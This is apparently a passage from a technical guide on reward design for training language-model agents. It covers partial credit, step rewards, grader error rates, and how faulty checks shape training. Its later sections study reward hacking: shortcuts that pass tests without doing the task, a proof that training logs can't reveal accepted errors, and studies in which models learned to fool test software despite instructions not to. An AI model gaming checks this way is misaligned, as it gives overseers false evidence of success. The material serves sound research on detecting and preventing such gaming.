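*Maco-RL* used a model grader that was too lenient about tool calls the software couldn't read. One attempt earned full reward although the software had rejected its calls 90 times in 144 turns. Two training steps later, rejected calls appeared in all 256 office attempts in the batch and affected 94% of the turns, and the reward collapsed. Zhang and colleagues eventually ended an attempt with zero reward at its first malformed call, gave credit only for actions that had an observable effect, and shortened the attempts. Training then remained stable for the 100 further steps they report. Code can decide whether a call is well formed, so leaving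 that decision to a model was a poor choice.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

A better grader can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's answers to medical questions before and after training with the stronger grader. The panel's models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

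On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. Its answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The researchers didn't train with a different balance, so they haven't shown that this balance caused the decline. The judgments without a rubric also came from models, not people.

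One remedy is to add items about what a good result must avoid, such as the last one in the spending rubric, but useful items of this kind are hard to write. Gunjal and colleagues included items about likely mistakes, and removing them left the score at 37.2%. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily predict which mistakes another model will make. Real failures from early training attempts are probably a better source of these items.

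### How much to leave to a model grader

The case for model graders is that much useful work consists of explanations, judgments and documents, which rewards based only on code checks would leave out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining exact checks with rubric rewards outperformed either alone.

Model graders can help even where tests exist. Xiaomi trained a model on coding tasks with tests alone, and again with tests plus a model grader that ranked the passing solutions. The model trained on tests alone increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation and added speculative code to improve its chances of passing. The model trained with the grader tended to make smaller changes that were easier to maintain. These findings come from Xiaomi's own audits.

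The argument for restricting rewards to code is that code is cheap to run and grades consistently. Xiaomi rejected model grading for tasks in which an agent reproduces a known security flaw, because the grader gave different verdicts on the same submission. A program that compares the type and location of the resulting crash gives the same answer every time. Grading also accounted for about $330,000 of the $2.6 million cost of reinforcement learning for the company's larger model, or 12.7%.

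The evidence favours using both code and a model grader. Code should decide whether a result earns any reward, and the model grader should only distinguish between results that pass. This works well for the spending summary, because the most serious faults are a false total and an altered ledger, and code can detect both. It works less well for a reply to a complaint, where the worst fault may be promising a refund that the company doesn't owe. A model grader then has to decide a mandatory item, and the designer should first compare its judgments on that item with those of people who handle complaints. If they often disagree, it is safer to leave the wording out of the reward and teach it by imitation.

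## Choosing between pass/fail reward, partial credit and step rewards

The designer has to decide how much reward to give for a check's results. A pass/fail rule gives an agent no reward for half-finishing a task, but on a long task the agent may rarely earn any reward.

### How long tasks make success rare

Suppose a task requires 40 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the attempt, the chance of success is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. At 90% per step, it falls to 1.5%. To succeed half the time, the agent would have to get each step right 98.3% of the time.

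Real agents can undo some mistakes, which improves their chances, but an early mistake can also cause later ones. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observed that coding agents often recovered from an unproductive search by opening more relevant files, but rarely abandoned a wrong idea about the cause of a bug.

Rare success is a particular problem for the standard training method, which compares attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it gives attempt $i$ the advantage

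$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training encourages attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. If 4 of 16 attempts at the bug repair pass, each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. If only 1 of 8 passes, the figures are 2.65 and −0.38, so a rare success gets a stronger push.

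If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability of this for a pass/fail reward as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The first term covers groups in which every attempt succeeds, and the second covers groups in which every attempt fails.

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
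|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 27% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

Groups in which every attempt gets the same pass/fail result are also common in practice. Yao and colleagues trained a coding agent on groups of eight attempts and ran the attempts to completion for analysis. In 43.8% of the groups, all eight had the same result. Agrawal and colleagues counted only groups in which every attempt failed. Before training, their two maths models failed every attempt on 42% to 46% of the problems in one collection and 79% to 83% in a harder one. One pass through the training problems lowered these shares by less than 6 percentage points.

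### Remedies that keep the pass/fail reward

A designer can make the task easier at first. If the agent starts the 40-step task with 30 steps already done, its chance of success rises from 13% to 60%. The designer can move the starting point back as the agent improves. For the date parser, the first version of the task could name the faulty function. The designer still has to test the agent on the full task, because an agent that always starts near the end never practises the beginning. Imitation training before reinforcement learning can also raise the success rate.

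Another option is to discard groups in which every attempt earned the same reward and replace them with new ones. Yao and colleagues allowed up to four such retries in their training program. This keeps each update full of useful comparisons, but it can take many attempts. At a 2% success rate with groups of eight, it takes an average of 6.7 groups, or 54 attempts, to get one with mixed results. Discarding groups also shifts training towards tasks of medium difficulty, since the hardest tasks rarely produce a mixed group.

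Larger groups make a signal more likely on any one hard task. At a 2% success rate, there is a 27% chance that all 64 attempts in a group fail and give no signal. But the same 64 attempts could cover eight tasks of this difficulty in groups of eight, and on average 1.2 of those groups would have mixed results. A large group is therefore most useful when the designer has few tasks or needs the agent to learn a specific one.

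A critic, a second network that predicts an attempt's score, removes the need for groups of attempts at the same task. Yang and colleagues used one to train T1, their terminal agent, partly so that a batch of 512 attempts could cover 512 different tasks. The agent trained with a critic solved 56.2% of the benchmark tasks after 10 updates, while one trained with group comparison on the same tasks and reward solved 51.7% after both 10 and 20 updates.

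This was a short trial, and the 4.5-point difference amounts to only four of the 89 tasks. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on AppWorld, where their group method, LOOP, clearly beat training with a critic.

A critic also needs training beforehand. Yang and colleagues measured its quality by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant guess. An untrained critic started at −33.6, so its predictions initially added noise to the learning signal. A critic already trained on other terminal tasks stayed between 0.71 and 0.86 for most of the run.

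Even a perfect critic can't detect progress that the reward doesn't measure. If every attempt at a task fails, the critic learns to predict 0, and the difference between prediction and reward disappears. In Yang and colleagues' smaller experiments, training the critic faster improved its predictions, but the agent's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and the reward needed attention.

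### Rewarding each passed test

T1's reward gives credit for incomplete solutions. Each task's verifier reports its assertions separately, and the agent earns

$$r = \frac{P}{20},$$

where $P$ is the number of assertions that pass at the end. Yang and colleagues call this a "dense process reward", but it arrives only once, after the last step. It is therefore partial credit for the outcome, and the critic has to work out which steps contributed.

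They chose to count the assertions passed rather than use the share passed because their harder tasks have more assertions. Passing 10 of 20 on a hard task can take much more work than passing 2 of 4 on an easy one, although both shares are 50%. They designed the assertions to represent equal amounts of work, but acknowledge that this is only approximate.

The divisor stays at 20 throughout training so the critic has a consistent target. The typical task has four assertions and the largest has about 35, so the reward can exceed 1. If the program can't read the list of assertions, it uses the pass/fail result instead. A solved task with four assertions then earns 1 instead of 0.2, which in principle rewards an agent for making the list unreadable.

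Yang and colleagues had earlier used a rule that gave a reward of 1 for full success and otherwise 0.4 times the share of assertions passed. The table compares this rule with the count and with pass/fail.

| Result | Pass/fail | Share, at most 0.4 before full success | Count divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, 2 of 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Easy task, 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hard task, 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
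| Hard task, 19 of 20 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Hard task, 20 of 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reward is the number of assertions passed, completing half of a hard task earns more than twice as much as completing all of an easy one. Tasks with many assertions therefore tend to have more influence on training. This doesn't give the agent an incentive to abandon easy tasks, because it can't choose its tasks and the critic can learn to predict different scores for them.

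The smaller reward for finishing is a greater concern. When the reward is the fraction of requirements met, an agent that meets 19 of 20 gets 95% of the full reward, even if the result is useless without the last one. The earlier rule gives a much larger reward for finishing than for nearly finishing.

Partial credit also depends on what the designer counts. The date-parser check tries 148,800 dates, and the unrepaired parser fails only on the 97 leap days, so an agent that does nothing would pass 99.93% of the dates. An agent that gives February 29 days in every year would do slightly worse, with 303 failures, even though it found the faulty table. Partial credit should count requirements, such as "accepts leap days" and "rejects 29 February in other years", and should give nothing for conditions that already held at the start unless the agent also makes progress.

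### What the T1 runs can show

Yang and colleagues report one run with a pass/fail reward and two with the count. All scores are for Terminal-Bench 2.1.

| | Pass/fail | Count, larger task collection | Count, selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 14,601 | 37,484 | 15,000 |
| Starting model | Base model | Model after imitation training | Model after imitation training |
| Critic at the start | Untrained | Prepared | Prepared |
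| Score before | 43.8% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Best score | 47.2% | 59.9% | 64.0% |

The pass/fail run improved on its own starting model but never reached 49.4%, where the other two runs started. Besides the differences in the table, the runs differed in a technique that stabilises training for this type of model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the reward.

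The group-comparison trial used the same reward and selected tasks but showed no upward trend, so the reward is less likely to explain the whole gain. The 64.0% may also slightly overstate performance, because it is the best of the scores that the researchers measured every ten updates on the same 89 tasks.

The gain was also uneven. Reinforcement learning raised the score on medium-difficulty tasks from 58% to 78%, but on hard tasks only from 30% to 33%, even though hard tasks were the reason for introducing partial credit.

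Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *VICT*, training a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, an imitation online shop. The model succeeded on 77.6% of the ALFWorld tasks and 66.1% of the WebShop tasks when rewarded only for the outcome, and on 88.6% and 78.2% when rewarded for each condition in the check. Partial credit can therefore help considerably when the conditions are suitable, at least on these fairly simple tasks.

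Partial credit doesn't guarantee that attempts will have different scores. Yao and colleagues also trained an agent with the share of tests passed as its reward, and in 34.3% of its groups, all the attempts still had the same score.

### Longer episodes

A reward for each passed test gives the agent a reason to keep working after it has passed some of them. This is useful up to a point, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control. Even with a length penalty, episodes grew beyond 50 turns.

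The full-size model's training episodes roughly doubled from 10 to 21 turns and then levelled off, while its benchmark score continued to rise. But it also took more turns in the final evaluation, averaging 94 per task, compared with 32 before reinforcement learning. On six unsolved tasks that the researchers examined, it took 164 to 473 turns and ran out of time.

Episodes can also grow longer for reasons unrelated to the reward. In another run, 98% of the agent's attempts to summarise its own history failed because of a configuration error. The agent repeated steps it no longer had a record of, and the average episode grew from 22 to 30 turns. A designer should therefore read some of the longer episodes before adding a penalty.

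### Step rewards that preserve the goal

Partial credit still arrives at the end, while a reward during the episode can show the agent sooner that it is making progress. But a badly designed step reward can earn the agent more than finishing the task. Suppose the expense agent gets 0.3 each time it enters the correct €362 in the ledger, and 1 for completing the claim. It can collect 1.2 by entering the amount four times, deleting it after each of the first three, without ever writing to the employee.

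Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of step reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how promising the state is. For an agent, the state includes the records and the transcript so far. Moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns the extra reward

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

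where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials between the start and the end each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the potential to 0 at the end of every episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence the starting state, so the extra rewards change every policy's average total by the same amount, and any policy that was best without them is still best.

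Here is one set of potentials for the expense claim, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Event | Potential afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| The episode starts | 0 | – |
| The agent reads the policy | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| The agent reads the receipts | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| The agent enters €362 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| The agent sends the message and finishes | 0 | −0.7 |

The extra rewards add up to 0, so a successful agent still earns 1 in total. If the agent deletes the ledger entry, the potential falls back to 0.4 and the agent loses the 0.3. If it stops early, it loses whatever it has collected.

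The guarantee covers only which policy is best. Training may still fail to find that policy, or find it no faster, and shaping doesn't correct a faulty outcome reward. Because the extra rewards cancel, they have no effect when training gives every step the episode's total. A group of eight failures would still have eight totals of 0. Shaping can help a method that evaluates each step partly by what happens immediately afterwards, such as one whose critic uses only the next few steps.

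Some learned step rewards come with a similar claim. In *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a second model to prefer successful attempts. They then reward each action to which this model assigns a higher probability than the previous version of the agent did. They present this as potential-based shaping, but the step rewards add up to an estimate of the attempt's quality, plus other terms, instead of cancelling. The proof also assumes that the second model fits the preferences perfectly. The protection is therefore weaker in practice than when a designer defines the potential directly.

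### Step rewards from the check or a solver

A check often contains information about which action mattered, and a single final score discards it. Li and colleagues' method, VICT, divides the check into separate conditions and uses the log to find the actions that changed, revealed or finalised the facts behind each one. It then adjusts the advantage of those actions:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \lambda\,\text{clip}(V_{i,t}, -c, c).$$

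$A_i$ is the ordinary advantage of attempt $i$, $V_{i,t}$ is the traced credit for its action at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The clip function limits the traced credit to between $-c$ and $c$. If an attempt at the expense task fails only because the message gives the wrong amount, the adjustment can discourage the message more than the correct ledger entry.

This raised success to 93.7% on ALFWorld and 83.6% on WebShop, about 5 points higher than with a reward for each condition. When Li and colleagues assigned the credit to random actions, success fell to 79.4% and 67.3%, close to the results with outcome reward alone. The benefit therefore depended on linking conditions to the right actions.

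Connecting a check to VICT took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training took 12% to 17% longer on these two benchmarks. The method lacks the kind of guarantee that potential-based shaping has. It also makes no adjustment when an attempt's ordinary advantage is close to 0, so it doesn't help when every attempt in a group earned the same reward.

For some tasks, a program can calculate a good next step from any position. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used such solvers to score each action in three puzzles. An action earned 1 if it was among the solver's preferred actions. Other legal actions usually earned 0, and illegal ones earned −1. The table shows the share of puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model solved.

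| Puzzle | Before training | Outcome reward | Step rewards from a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5.2% | 12.2% | 28.4% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 29.0% | 80.6% |
| Minesweeper | 0.2% | 4.2% | 32.6% |

These are large gains, but the solver did more than assign rewards. At each position, the model proposed four actions, and the program continued with one of the highest-scoring ones. The model therefore practised from better positions than it would have reached alone. The researchers also did not match the total compute the two methods used.

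Few office or software tasks have such a solver, and those that do may have many good routes, as the varied solutions of LOOP's agent showed. In Sokoban, a move that led to a slightly longer solution earned 0. Yuan and colleagues also replaced the solver with a stronger language model on customer-service tasks and report an improvement over outcome rewards, though that model can make mistakes that a puzzle solver can't.

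### The dispute over outcome and process supervision

Researchers disagreed about whether to reward results or steps before they trained today's agents. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two on school maths problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Both kinds of feedback led to about equally accurate final answers, and outcome feedback needed less human labelling. But getting the reasoning right too required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated that feedback.

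In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step feedback on competition math problems. A reward model trained on people's judgments of each step picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. Both models only chose among finished solutions, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a solver is trained on their scores and can learn to exploit their mistakes.

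Agrawal and colleagues tested this with their own maths models. When the only reward was the product of a process reward model's step scores, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% when trained with an ordinary outcome reward. On a set of hard problems, the process scores rose during training while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. A second process reward model, not used in training, gave the resulting solutions very low scores.

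VeriGate uses the outcome when a group contains both correct and incorrect attempts, and uses step scores only when every attempt fails. It adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then compares the sum with the average for the group. This gives more credit to steps that lead to good work later.

Agrawal and colleagues report average relative improvements over outcome-only training of about 20% for their smaller model and 12% for their larger one across six benchmarks. Low starting scores magnify these relative gains. On the AIME competition, for example, the larger model's 50% gain came from solving 3 problems out of 30 instead of 2. In absolute terms, the average score rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The safeguard of using the multiplied step scores only in groups that failed completely had a larger effect, with the smaller model's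 GSM8K score recovering from 31% to 71%.

Yao and colleagues compared the two approaches on coding. To train one agent, they stopped each attempt after 40 turns, and a language model scored the unfinished work against a rubric for that task. A stronger model had written the rubrics by comparing earlier successes and failures. That agent solved 51.6% of the test problems, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts and test results. It also used 53% fewer tokens during training, not counting the tokens used to collect the earlier attempts and write the rubrics.

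When two attempts had different test results, the rubric favoured the successful one only 61% of the time. The scores were also comparable only between attempts at the same stage. In a separate experiment with another model, the average score rose from 0.43 after 10 steps to 0.85 after 100, although the attempts' final outcomes were the same. An agent rewarded for each increase would therefore have earned most of its reward simply by continuing.

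The dispute is now mostly about whether step scores remain reliable when an agent trains on them. The best results here come from using programs to verify the steps, while learned scores did the most damage when they replaced the outcome reward. But an outcome reward alone still reinforces careless steps in a successful attempt. A sensible default is to rank attempts by outcome and use step information to divide the credit among the steps within each attempt.

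### Side effects and the choice of reward

Partial credit needs an exception for harmful side effects. Suppose the expense check gives 0.25 each for the correct ledger entry, the correct message, the required look-ups and leaving other records alone. In a group of eight attempts, seven do the look-ups and change nothing, so they earn 0.5. The eighth does the look-ups, pays the claim correctly and writes the correct message, but deletes a colleague's entry, so it earns 0.75.

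The eighth attempt has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single complete success would get alongside seven failures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a lead of 0.25 and a lead of 1. Training would therefore strongly encourage the attempt that damaged the ledger. If the deletion cancels all of the attempt's credit, its advantage becomes −2.65.

The tutoring agent's reward also cancelled all credit when the agent made a critical error. LOOP's agent improved even though it could earn part of the reward after an unwanted change, so this rule isn't always necessary for learning. The rule is still safer when the damage would be serious. If nearly every early attempt causes damage, the rule makes the reward sparse again, and the designer should begin with imitation or easier tasks.

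| Situation | Reward to try first | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The agent succeeds in roughly 10% to 90% of attempts | Pass/fail | Replace groups with equal rewards |
| Success is rare, but good transcripts or easier versions exist | Pass/fail after imitation or on easier tasks | Test on the full task |
| Success is very rare, and the check has separate, meaningful requirements | Partial credit, with a large extra reward for finishing | Track full success and episode length |
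| The agent sometimes succeeds, and the log links actions to requirements | Pass/fail with traced credit for actions | Confirm that the links are correct |
| A program can find good next steps from any state | Step rewards from that program | Accept every equally good step |
| Every attempt fails, and only a learned model can tell them apart | Learned step scores for those groups only | Compare the scores with actual success |
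| The agent causes a harmful side effect | 0, regardless of other progress | Detect the damage with code where possible |

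## What training does with a faulty check

Every check makes mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow the agent's learning, but if the agent can cause them, it may learn to do so. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A check that misjudges 5% of attempts at random can still train a good agent, while one that misjudges less than 1% can ruin an agent if its errors all reward the same shortcut.

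### Errors that fall at random

Suppose the check accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of failed attempts and rejects a fraction $\beta$ of successful ones, however the agent went about the task. A successful attempt then earns $1-\beta$ on average and a failed one earns $\alpha$. If the agent truly succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, its average reward is

$$\bar r = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,p.$$

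The constant $\alpha$ has no effect on learning, because training compares attempts with one another. The remaining term is true success multiplied by $1-\alpha-\beta$. If both error rates are 5%, a change that raises true success by 10 points raises the measured reward by 9. If the two rates add up to 1, the signal disappears, and if they add up to more, training makes the agent worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor on the stated assumption that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt succeeded.

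The standard training method also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes random errors more costly on hard tasks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap between the average advantage of a successful attempt and that of a failed one becomes

$$\frac{1-\alpha-\beta}{\sqrt{\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}}.$$

When 50% of attempts truly succeed, a check that wrongly rejects 5% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures reduces this gap from 2 to 1.8, the expected 10%. When only 2% truly succeed, the same error rates reduce it from 7.1 to 3.6. The false accepts increase the standard deviation of the rewards, so dividing by it shrinks the gap further.

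Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts at each. They reversed some of the test verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems on the first try.

| False accepts | False rejects | Factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
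| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The factor predicts the order well, and a check that was slightly worse than a coin toss removed almost all of the model's ability. But in two settings with the same factor, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. A likely reason is that, at the untrained model's success rate, the formula gives a gap more than twice as large with 70% false rejects as with 70% false accepts.

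According to the theory, training with a noisy check takes longer than training with a perfect one but produces an equally good agent, as long as the factor is positive. The experiment can't confirm this because training stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind.

### Why false accepts are costly when success is rare

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts at hard tasks and succeeds in 2% of them, and the check passes 5% of the failures and rejects 5% of the successes.

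| | Real successes | Real failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Accepted | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Rejected | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Only 190 of the 680 rewarded attempts, or 28%, are real successes. With the same check, the share would be 68% if the agent succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and 95% if it succeeded in half. Removing every false reject would raise the 28% only to 29%, but cutting false accepts from 5% to 1% would raise it to 66%. So for hard tasks, designers should usually reduce false accepts first.

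If the errors are random, the 490 mistakes involve many different ways of failing, and their effects largely cancel out over many updates. Individual updates still become much less reliable. With groups of 16, about 72% of groups contain no real success, and in more than half of those, the check accepts at least one failed attempt. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a single real success would get. Discarding groups with equal rewards doesn't remove these groups, because their results appear mixed.

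### Errors that the agent can cause

Now suppose the check judges honest work perfectly, and honest work succeeds 30% of the time. The agent can also take a shortcut, such as writing code that handles only the inputs in the test. The shortcut never achieves the intended outcome, but the check accepts it 90% of the time. At the start, the agent uses the shortcut in 1 attempt out of 100, so the odds of the shortcut against honest work are 1 to 99. The shortcut earns more reward, so assume each update doubles these odds.

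| Updates | Attempts using the shortcut | Measured reward | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 29.7% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.34 | 27.8% |
| 5 | 24% | 0.45 | 22.7% |
| 6 | 39% | 0.54 | 18.2% |
| 7 | 56% | 0.64 | 13.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.85 | 2.6% |

After seven updates, the odds are 128 to 99 and the shortcut is more common than honest work. The measured reward has doubled, while true success has fallen by more than half. Here the odds are assumed to double with each update. If they rose by only 10% each time, the shortcut would still overtake honest work, but it would take 49 updates.

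Before training, this check looks better than the one with random errors. It accepts 1.3% of failed attempts and rejects no successful ones, and 97% of the attempts it rewards are successful. By the seventh update, it accepts 58% of failed attempts, although the check itself has not changed. Training has shifted the agent towards the kinds of failure that the check accepts, which breaks the stable relationship that the counterpart of Prentice's criterion requires.

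Training favors the shortcut because honest attempts often fail. If they succeeded 95% of the time, training would favor them over the shortcut, which the check accepts 90% of the time. Training also can't reinforce the shortcut until the agent tries it, but this is a weak safeguard, because an agent that takes the shortcut in 1% of its attempts will produce about five examples in a batch of 512.

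Errors can also do harm without such an extreme shortcut. Cai and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with a check that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% of those in riskier ones, such as decimals. The check always gave the same verdict on the same response to a problem. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training. The simple theory would predict slower improvement rather than a decline, because the factor was 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for risky ones.

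Cai and colleagues also tested corrections for known error rates. One replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

If the check accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted attempt and −0.14 for a rejected one. Real successes then average exactly 1 and failures exactly 0. In the experiment with answer formats, this correction raised the final score to 31.2%, and a variant that needs only the false-reject rate reached 31.9%. Standardising rewards within a group would cancel the correction, so the researchers put the corrected values directly into the update. The runs therefore also differed in how they scaled rewards, which may account for some of the improvement.

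These corrections help with errors that a designer can describe by a rate. They can't remove a shortcut, because every accepted attempt still gets the same corrected reward, so the designer has to find the shortcut and change the check.

### When accepted errors take over

In the example, the shortcut was bound to spread because it earned more reward than honest work. The outcome is harder to predict when correct answers and wrong answers that the check accepts both earn a reward of 1. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. It assumes a fixed check that accepts every correct answer, and models training as a smooth increase in the acceptance rate.

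Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For each group of answers, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the logarithm of the group's probability rises fastest. The subscripts $G$, $H$ and $N$ stand for correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Moya and colleagues prove that $q$ grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0.$$

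The first term measures whether a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose most rejected attempts to fix the date parser never touch the month table. Rewarding correct repairs then teaches the agent to edit the table, which may favour the crude repair (29 days in every February) over the correct one. In that case the term is positive. If correct attempts differ from rejected ones mainly because the agent read the project carefully, rewarding them may make the crude repair less likely relative to the correct one, which would make the term negative.

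The second term is never negative, and it grows with the share of accepted errors because it reflects their own contribution to the update. Accepted errors can therefore reinforce themselves, but their share doesn't always grow, because the first term can outweigh this effect.

An agent can improve even while a growing share of its accepted answers is wrong. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%. Correct answers then rise from 36% to 42% of all attempts. If acceptance next reaches 80% and the wrong share 60%, correct answers fall to 32%. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start and fell throughout when 50% were. When the initial share was 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so an early improvement may not last.

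### What the training record leaves out

During training, a developer can record every task, answer, verdict and parameter update. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, even a complete record isn't enough to tell whether the check is accepting errors.

The argument compares two situations, one in which every answer the check accepts is correct and one in which some of those answers are wrong. The check gives the same verdicts in both, so with the same random choices the agent produces the same answers and receives the same rewards and updates, which makes the two training records identical. A monitor that uses only the record must raise an alarm in both situations or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them. For the same reason, no automatic adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

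This rules out a guarantee, but a monitor can still succeed by using knowledge from outside the record. For example, someone who knows the rule for century years can read a date parser and see that an accepted repair is wrong. A rising reward curve doesn't contain that information, and the shortcut example shows that the curve can look good while the agent gets worse.

Audits can supply the missing information, and Moya and colleagues use them to correct each update. They work out which change would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would alter how fast the acceptance rate is rising. If the check accepts every correct answer, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of an accepted error. The correction doesn't change how fast this total rises, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

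This guarantee depends heavily on the assumption of no false rejects. If the check also rejects some correct answers, the agent may give fewer correct answers, and its total success can fall even as accepted errors decline. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over directly to software tests, which often reject correct repairs. The proof that the record is insufficient still holds, because allowing false rejects only adds to the possible situations that can't be distinguished from the record alone.

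Moya and colleagues also tested the correction on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, and an answer was correct only if every digit was right. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint whose last two digits were correct and whose earlier part was wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that passed the check and 40% answers that failed it.

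| Training method | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2.2% |
| With a quarter of accepted answers audited | 95.2% |
| With all accepted answers audited | 97.2% |

The check accepted 99.4% of the answers from the model trained by the standard method, but the researchers had built the task around one obvious flaw and taught the model to exploit it in advance. The audits also made no mistakes. Auditing a quarter of the answers may be far too little when there are many different errors, some rare.

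### Whether agents find the flaws without help

Several studies have tested how readily models learn to exploit a check, and their results vary widely. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a mostly failed attempt to train models to do so. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploitable check, plus a secure check for comparison. It tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the exploitable and secure rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Part of that gap came from honest attempts that were faulty but passed weak tests.

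EleutherAI then trained models by imitation on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without being asked, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in less than 5%.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute had more success producing hacking through reinforcement learning. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom used difficult programming problems and left open three ways to make the test software report a pass. In one setting, the prompt included a description of these methods and an instruction not to use them. All four models in the study still learned to use them in most runs.

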